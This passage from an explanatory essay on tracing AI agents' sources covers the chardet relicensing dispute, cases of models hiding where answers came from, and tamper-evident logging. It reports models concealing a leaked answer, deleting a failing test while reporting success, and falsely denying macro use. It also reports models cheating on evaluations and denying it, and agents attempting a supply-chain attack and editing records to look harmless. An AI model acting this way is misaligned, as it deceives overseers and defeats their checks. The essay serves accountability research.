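His summary of the transcripts does not fully match the detailed list, however. He writes that sub-agents read old code in three sessions despite his instructions, while the list has five sessions with old files, most of them opened at his request. He also says that Claude never read the language-model files "beyond grepping for `charset_name` strings", a search that no entry describes. That search probably returned little more than encoding names, but its absence from the list is a good reason to work from the raw transcripts.

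The permission settings allowed more retrieval than Blanchard intended. He had pre-approved only git commands, but git can download a repository or print files from another one on the same disk. The sub-agents got `universaldetector.py` through a separate GitHub tool, which the git pre-approval didn't cover. Blanchard may have approved that request without noticing, or another setting may have allowed it.

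Blanchard also has an interest in the result, and he supplied the transcripts. But the transcripts include a damaging episode that he could have left out, and they contradict his own claim about having no access. Someone doctoring the record would probably have removed the February 27 material first.

### A table that the log can explain

The transcripts are most useful for a match that Blanchard explains differently. He ran Copydetect, which compares files by their fingerprints, and it scored the old `universaldetector.py` and the new `detector.py` as 10% similar. Part of the overlap is the public interface, which he kept on purpose. The rest includes code for counting null bytes and a table that maps encoding names to related ones, such as ASCII to Windows-1252 and EUC-KR to CP949.

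Blanchard says anyone would arrive at such a table independently from the Unicode specification. But his own log shows that on February 27 the sub-agents extracted the entries of `LEGACY_MAP`, a table of encoding-name remappings, from the same old file. `LEGACY_MAP` is very likely the table that Copydetect matched. To confirm this, an investigator could compare the two tables entry by entry and find the commit that introduced the new one. If that commit came after the sub-agents' report, Claude almost certainly copied the table. The same check would help with the null-byte code, which can't have come from the February 27 read if Claude had already written it.

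Even so, the table would add little support to Pilgrim's case. chardet's *Changelog* credits Blanchard with adding the renaming feature in 2022, so he probably wrote the table too. The changelog also mentions a web standard that requires browsers to treat ASCII as Windows-1252, so at least some entries follow a public rule. Even if Claude copied the table, Blanchard may not have infringed anyone's copyright.

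### What a score of 1.29% is worth

JPlag found three matches between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, totalling 47 tokens, and none of them suggests copying. One is a block of import statements, one sets up a command-line tool, and the third pairs a list of language codes with some unrelated variables.

The average similarity of 0.04% is less informative than the maximum because version 6.0.0 had about 293,000 lines, most of them generated, and the new version has about 4,000. The detection code carried over unchanged from version 5.2.0 to 6.0.0, yet the average similarity between those versions was only 3.3%, while the maximum was 80%.

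Moumoula and colleagues tested whether a low JPlag score is evidence that code was written independently. They had coding agents rewrite six open-source Python projects with the original code in the working folder. In 54 of these rewrites, the prompt asked for a completely new architecture. Their median JPlag similarity to the originals was 12.6%, and the lowest was 1.8%. Rewrites of unrelated projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 scored 10.5% or less against their own originals. An agent can therefore have access to the source and still produce code that JPlag can't distinguish from unrelated work.

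Chardet's score is lower than any in the study, but we can't tell how much this favours Blanchard, if at all. The researchers didn't run agents from a specification alone, so we don't know how much more often independent work would score that low. Five of the six projects also rely heavily on machine-learning libraries, whereas chardet's value lies in its own algorithms.

Scores also varied a lot between identical runs. Claude rewrote one project three times and scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Somebody could run an agent several times and publish only the lowest score. The session timeline helps check for this because it should show repeated rewrites.

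Blanchard's other measurement, `git blame`, attributes none of the new lines to Pilgrim. This is weak evidence, because the command lists whoever last changed each line, and Blanchard committed what Claude wrote. His claim to 510 of the 567 lines in `universaldetector.py` has the same weakness. If Pilgrim devised a line and Blanchard later reformatted it, `git blame` would attribute it to Blanchard.

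The comparison of designs is much better evidence. Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that a translation of chardet into Lisp would have a low similarity score, yet most people would call it derived from the original. But a translation would keep the old design, and version 7 doesn't appear to. The old code ran dozens of probers in parallel, each with its own running score. The new code passes the text through 12 stages that remove candidates or return an answer, and it scores pairs of bytes by a different method. Blanchard also made this comparison himself, so an independent programmer should repeat it before anyone relies on it in court.

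### What Blanchard and Claude already knew

In a clean-room rewrite, the person who writes the specification is allowed to know the original code. Blanchard's decade of work on chardet would be no problem if he had only written the specification, but he also reviewed and revised every part of the result. He says one reason he used Claude was to keep his habits from the old code out of the new code.

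His knowledge could have reached the code through his prompts, the design document or his corrections, all of which are open to inspection. The initial requirements include a compatible interface, speed and accuracy, but don't describe how the old detector worked. One requirement does come from experience with the old code, but it steers the rewrite away from that code by ruling out the huge tables that had made chardet slow to load.

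Claude's own knowledge of chardet is harder to check. Willison thought it very likely that Claude had been trained on the library. Blanchard's *chardet architecture regurgitation* contains a long description of chardet that Claude wrote without searching. The description covers the old state machines in detail, but it gets the hierarchy of probers wrong, leaves several out and invents names for states that have none in the source. Claude evidently knew the design well. The errors suggest it couldn't reliably recite the code, although a different prompt might have drawn out more.

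In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker, a lawyer, argues that an AI system can act as a neutral party between the specification and the new code. Moumoula and colleagues are more doubtful, because an agent can read public source code while it writes, and nobody can separate it from what it learned in training. The February 27 session supports the concern about reading source code.

The logs therefore establish all four links, from availability to use, for the encoding eras, the character tables and parts of the compatibility code. For the detection engine, they establish only that the old source was available. Claude probably didn't copy the engine by retrieving it, but it may have copied it from memory, which would leave no log entry. A court also couldn't determine from the logs whether the material Claude took is protected expression.

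### Where the dispute stands

Several experts side with Blanchard on the copyright question. Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, wrote that he saw no basis for requiring the LGPL for version 7.0.0, since nobody had identified protected material that survived from earlier versions. Meeker thinks this is probably right. She also considers the rewrite one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen, although Blanchard calls it only an approximation of a clean room.

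On March 24, Blanchard changed the licence again, to 0BSD, which doesn't require users to keep a copyright notice. He wanted to avoid the question of whether anyone can own copyright in AI-generated code. The change doesn't resolve Pilgrim's objection, because if the code still falls under the LGPL, 0BSD is no more valid than the MIT licence.

The change also altered the changelog, whose March 2 entry originally said "MIT-licensed" and now says "0BSD-licensed" under the same date. A later entry explains the switch, but someone who read only the March 2 entry would get the original licence wrong.

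Corbet predicted in March that the new licence would probably stand unless Pilgrim brought in lawyers, which would be expensive and uncertain. In June, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) still treated the legal outcome as open. Blanchard has continued to develop the rewritten code under the old name, and released version 7.6.0 on August 14.

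## Agents that hide their sources, and records they do not control

In the chardet dispute, Blanchard published transcripts that contradicted his claim to have worked without access to the old code. His claim was wrong, but that doesn't prove he meant to deceive anyone, and the same caution applies to agents. An agent can omit its source, give a false account of how it got an answer, or try to keep people from finding the source. Showing each of these takes different evidence, and an investigator who relies on the agent's own account could miss all three.

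### Omission, misreport and concealment

Suppose the agent that fixed tabkit, the invented spreadsheet library, saved the published fix as `p.diff` and copied the limit of 16,381 columns from it.

| Behaviour | Example | Evidence needed besides proof of copying | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: the agent doesn't mention the source | "I've fixed the bug" | The agent's complete reply | Nobody asked for sources |
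| Misreport: the agent presents a found answer as its own work | "I tested large files and found the limit" | A log complete enough to show that no such test took place | The model no longer had the fix in its context and guessed how it got the number |
| Concealment: the agent acts so that nobody will see the source | It deletes `p.diff` | A reason to think it deleted the file to hide the fix | It was deleting temporary files |

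A missing citation is at most evidence that the agent left out a source, because the search tools don't attach citations to code edits. The omission matters more if the user asked for a list of sources, but even then the agent may just have failed to follow the instruction.

An investigator can show that an agent misreported its work only if the agent said something specific enough to be false. "I tested large files" is false if the agent ran no such test, whereas "I've fixed the bug" can be true even if the agent copied every line. But models often describe their work inaccurately even when they have no source to hide, so a false account is weak evidence that the agent was trying to hide one. The makers of the research assistant *K-Dense BYOK* previously tested nine models on scientific requests, and their AI judges found overclaiming in 31.4% of assessments, more than any other failure.

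Concealment is the hardest to establish because it depends on why the agent acted. Deleting `p.diff` is weak evidence of concealment if the agent also deleted its other temporary files, stronger if it deleted only that file, and much stronger if it had just written that nobody should see the file.

To test why the agent deleted the file, an investigator can also restart the run just before the deletion and change the task to say that published fixes are allowed. If the agent deletes the file in 15 of 20 ordinary reruns but only 2 of 20 with permission, it is probably hiding the fix because of the rule. If it deletes the file equally often either way, tidying up is the better explanation.

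### An answer that a model disguised

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a clear case in which an earlier version of the model hid the source of an answer. The task's instructions barred the model from reading the database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without saying it had seen it, and changed how it presented the result to make it look less suspicious. It discussed how to do this in its written reasoning.

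The agent probably gained access by accident, but it concealed this deliberately. Its written reasoning is unusually good evidence because it records both the change and its purpose.

Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activations, the patterns of numbers it computes as it processes text. They found nothing concerning when the model wrote the broad search. Once the answer appeared, patterns they associate with cheating became active. While the model disguised the answer, patterns they associate with avoiding suspicion were active too. This supports the other evidence, but it depends on how the researchers interpreted each pattern. An outside investigator usually couldn't repeat the analysis, because it requires access to the model's internals.

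Anthropic describes cover-ups like this as rare and has not observed them in the final version of the model. The two transcripts it examined both came from earlier versions, and the other one involved a way around file permissions, not a leaked answer.

The same system card gives an example of omission. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, then reported that all five tests passed. The report was true but left out the deletion. In another case, the model misreported what it had done. The instructions ruled out macros (small programs that run inside a document), but the model used them and wrote in a line of its script that it hadn't.

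### What models admit when asked

Asking an agent whether it looked up the answer is easy, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well this works. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find a hidden flag. According to CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating*, the five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

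AISI defines cheating as any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. That includes searching the internet for a solution, but also attacking a computer that isn't part of the task or probing the evaluation software for the answer. The study's cheating rates therefore don't measure how often the models copied.

Another language model monitored the runs by reading each model's reasoning and actions and flagging attempts to cheat. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and they tested it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. They treat their results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts, which is reasonable if few false alarms remain.

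All five models tried to cheat in some runs, though many of these attempts may have failed. More capable models didn't clearly try more or less often. AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has affected those scores.

When AISI later asked the models about their behaviour, they did not reliably acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Models that admitted the action often said it was allowed. AISI notes that the model may have misunderstood the rules, so these answers don't prove that it was lying.

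A denial is weak evidence that an agent didn't copy. Suppose agents that copied admit it half the time, and agents that didn't copy never confess. Asking is then like checking a log that would show the copying half the time, and a denial lowers the probability that the agent copied from 50% only to 33%. An admission is more useful because the investigator can look for the source the agent names.

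The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes before each action, and it rarely wrote any before the actions the monitor marked. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it didn't have full access to their reasoning, so the finding comes from three models. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

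Reading the agent's reasoning is still worthwhile. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that AISI found monitors of GPT-5.6 Sol much less reliable when they saw only its actions than when they could also read its reasoning. Forkast also reports that the model's summaries for users frequently omitted or played down things it had called cheating in its reasoning. This account is second-hand but consistent with the July study. A source mentioned in an agent's reasoning is good evidence that the agent was exposed to it, but the lack of a mention is very weak evidence that it wasn't.

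### Recording outside the agent's reach

An agent's own account of its actions is unreliable, so developers should record them with a program the agent can't change. A security incident at AISI the same month illustrates why.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28. The data was going through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They then checked all 122 runs in the exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

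In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anyone who judged the agent only by the public page could have been misled.

AISI needed both its network monitoring and its transcripts. The network alert showed only that something was wrong. The transcripts contained the details of what the agent had done, but the behaviour began on July 25 and nobody acted on it until the alert three days later. AISI says its general monitoring detected the traffic only after the fact, and it is now building a way to monitor each run as it happens.

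We can't infer from this incident how often agents hide things in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve within the rules.

K-Dense BYOK applies the same principle to everyday research. The agent writes a notebook with its own account of what it is doing, while the application separately logs the agent's actions as it observes them. Each log entry records the tool, its inputs, the time, and a hash of each file read or written. The application labels each link between an action and a file as observed, inferred or declared. A link supported only by the agent's own statement stays "declared" permanently.

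This protects well against a false account in the notebook, but less well against an agent that tampers with the log. The agent has no tool for writing to the log, but the log is a plain-text file in the project folder. Because the agent can run commands with the same permissions as the researcher, it could presumably change the file with an ordinary shell command. It would be safer to send each entry to a separate machine where the agent's account can add lines but not alter them.

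The log has other gaps that could hide copying. It keeps only a shortened preview of tool inputs over 4 kilobytes, so it would hold just part of a long patch. If a sub-agent hands work to another sub-agent, the log doesn't record the second one at all. It also doesn't yet cover work on remote computers.

### A hash chain with three entries

An agent's operator may be able to alter a log that the agent can't access, and Wang and colleagues found no reported protection against later changes to the logs in any of the systems they compared. An unprotected log is fine for finding bugs, where the operator has no reason to falsify it, but not for settling a dispute in which the operator is a party.

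A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry gets a hash that depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

As before, H is a hash function and ‖ joins two texts. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*₀. Here are three entries from the tabkit log, with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer):

| *i* | Entry | Calculation | *h*ᵢ |
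|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Fixed starting value | `0000` |
| 1 | 10:06:20, download the fix to `p.diff` | H(`0000` ‖ entry 1) | `7c1e` |
| 2 | 10:06:44, print `p.diff` | H(`7c1e` ‖ entry 2) | `b940` |
| 3 | 10:07:30, edit `parser.py` | H(`b940` ‖ entry 3) | `2fd8` |

Suppose the developer later changes entry 2 to "print `README`". Anyone who recalculates its hash gets `51a3` instead of `b940`, so the change is obvious. If the developer replaces `b940` with `51a3`, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash depends on entry 2's. If the developer also replaces entry 3's hash with the recalculated value, `e07b`, the whole chain is consistent again.

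The chain therefore protects the log only if somebody else already has the final hash, `2fd8`. That person can see that the new chain ends in `e07b` and know that somebody has changed the log. Without an outside copy, the developer could also delete entry 3 and leave a valid chain of two entries.

The harness should regularly send its latest hash to an outsider during the run. If the outsider receives `2fd8` at 10:08, the developer can rewrite any of these entries undetected until then, unless the outsider already has an earlier hash. The outsider doesn't need to see the log itself.

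A hash chain can't show that an event was never logged. If a script downloaded the fix and the harness logged only "run `build.sh`", the chain would still be valid, but the log would not show the download. An investigator can sometimes find such gaps by comparing the log with an independent count. If the model's provider billed the developer for 60 calls and the log contains 52, eight calls are unaccounted for, though automatic retries might explain some of them.

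### Sealing a record with NovaFabric

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that can seal an agent's record when the run ends. The recorder hashes every file in the record and signs the result. It can also get a timestamp from an outside service, and it adds the seal to a log of earlier seals.

That log uses a Merkle tree. The program hashes the log's entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. Unlike a simple chain, the tree lets somebody use only a few other hashes to prove that an entry is in the log.

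Older versions of NovaFabric repeated the last hash in a level of the tree when that level had an odd number of hashes. The entries *a*, *b*, *c* therefore had the same root as *a*, *b*, *c*, *c*, so no one could tell from the root alone that someone had added a duplicate. In newer logs, the root also depends on the number of entries.

A valid seal is strong evidence that nobody has changed the files since the sealing. It is much weaker evidence that the files are complete or accurate, for several reasons that Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges:

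- If the recorder fails, the agent normally keeps running. The recorder notes the failure, but the missing events are lost.
- Sealing is optional. Without it, nothing checks the hashes.
- Anyone can set up a timestamping service and sign any time they like, so a timestamp is only as reliable as the service behind it.
- The agent's program can write to the folder that holds the record while it runs. NovaFabric looks for some kinds of tampering when the run ends, but not all.

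The last point matters most when an agent might hide something. If the agent changed an entry during the run and NovaFabric didn't detect the change, the seal would protect the false entry along with the true ones. The program that checks a seal can also be wrong. NovaFabric's web interface once reported altered evidence files as valid, and a later version fixed the error.

### Checking the website's records

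The website the agent visited can provide evidence that neither the agent nor its operator controls. Suppose the log of the server hosting the tabkit fix shows a request for `fix-815.patch` at 10:06:21 and a response of 2,140 bytes. The time and address match the agent's `curl` command, and the size matches the patch, so the two records support each other. If the developer's log had no such command, the server's entry would be a good reason to suspect that the developer's log was incomplete, provided the investigator could link the request to the agent.

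The internet address often isn't enough to make that link. The server also records the visiting program's name, but any program can send the name of an ordinary browser. If the website's owner is the person accusing the agent, an investigator should examine the server log as critically as the developer's log.

Signed requests can make the link stronger. In a scheme called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private, and publishes the other. The agent's software signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers the website's name and its own start and expiry times. The website checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature is very good evidence that the request came from somebody with the operator's private key, which an internet address alone can't establish.

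The signature identifies the operator, but not necessarily the run or the user. To find the run, the investigator would still have to match the request to the operator's log. A signature also does not prove that the page reached the model. An operator who wants to hide a visit can send an unsigned request, so a lack of signed requests is poor evidence that an agent did not visit the page.

### Text planted to catch a retrieval

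A website's owner can also plant text that exists nowhere else and see whether it appears in an agent's answer. The tabkit team might add a comment containing a random 12-digit number to its fix. An agent would have about one chance in a trillion of writing that number by luck. If the team first published the number after the model's training data ended, it can't have come from that data. If it then appears in an agent's answer, it must have come from the page, directly or through a copy.

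If the planted comment contains a different number for each visitor, a copied number would also show which download the text came from. But the visitor might be a search engine that later passed the page to the agent, so the number might not identify the agent's own request. An answer without the number is weak evidence against copying, because an agent can copy the code and drop the comment. The planted text should be harmless, because putting a wrong limit in a public fix to catch an agent could break the software of everyone else who uses the fix.

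Two companies used planted material as evidence against Perplexity, the AI search company, in 2025. In August, the internet security company Cloudflare said it had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, with instructions telling automated visitors to stay out. When its staff asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers described their contents. Cloudflare also accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser when websites blocked it. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of another company's browser service, and that fetching a page because a user asks about it is different from crawling the web.

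If Cloudflare's account of its test is right, Perplexity's answers are very strong evidence that the pages' content reached Perplexity. They are weaker evidence that Perplexity disguised its crawler, because they don't show which program fetched the pages. That accusation depends on Cloudflare's analysis of network traffic, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking such crawlers.

In October, Reddit sued Perplexity and several companies that collect data from the web. Reddit said it had created a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and that the post's content appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Reddit concluded that Perplexity or one of the other companies had taken the text from Google's results. Perplexity responded that it summarises and cites Reddit discussions and doesn't train AI models on them, but this doesn't explain how it obtained the post.

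If the post really was unavailable elsewhere, Reddit's test was a good way to show that the text had passed through Google, but it couldn't show who had collected it. In both disputes, companies allegedly did the concealing, and a model could have received the text without any sign of how its operator had obtained it. Proving that an operator disguised its requests therefore doesn't show that the agent hid anything.

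### The cost of independent records

Chaining 1,000 entries with SHA-256 adds about 32 kilobytes to a log. Almost all the storage goes to the text the agent sent and received. Checking a NovaFabric log of a million seals takes roughly two seconds.

That text is also the main privacy risk. NovaFabric stores the full prompts and replies of model calls in every recording mode, including "minimal". It removes the secrets it recognises, but its standard scanner misses passwords, some kinds of access key, and personal data in general.

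Deleting private text can conflict with protecting the log. If a customer asks the developer to delete a message, removing it breaks a simple hash chain. The developer can avoid this by chaining a hash of each message instead of the message itself. The chain then stays valid after the deletion, but nobody can read the deleted message. Wang and colleagues warn that a deletion may remove the material that somebody would need to check.

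An investigator who suspects that a deleted tool result was the tabkit fix can still check by hashing the public patch and comparing that hash with the one recorded for the deleted result. If the hashes match, the deleted text was the fix. This method works only for exact copies. Short private messages need a random string added before hashing, as short answers do in a commitment.

The reliability of independent records also depends on who holds them. K-Dense BYOK keeps its log on the researcher's computer, which protects privacy, but a researcher accused of copying could change it. The researcher cannot change a log held by the provider, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that a provider is not an independent witness of its own system.

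Outside evaluators have the same problem. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated that cheating. METR could read the model's raw reasoning because OpenAI gave it access. In return for sensitive information, METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal team review and approve the published account. METR disclosed this condition, but readers can't tell whether the review changed anything.

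A developer and a likely accuser could reduce this dependence by agreeing before the run on a third party to hold the records and on who could open the full log. The developer would send the third party the hashes during the run and an encrypted copy of the log at the end. This costs money and requires both sides to trust the third party, so it makes more sense for a benchmark with a public leaderboard than for everyday bug fixes.
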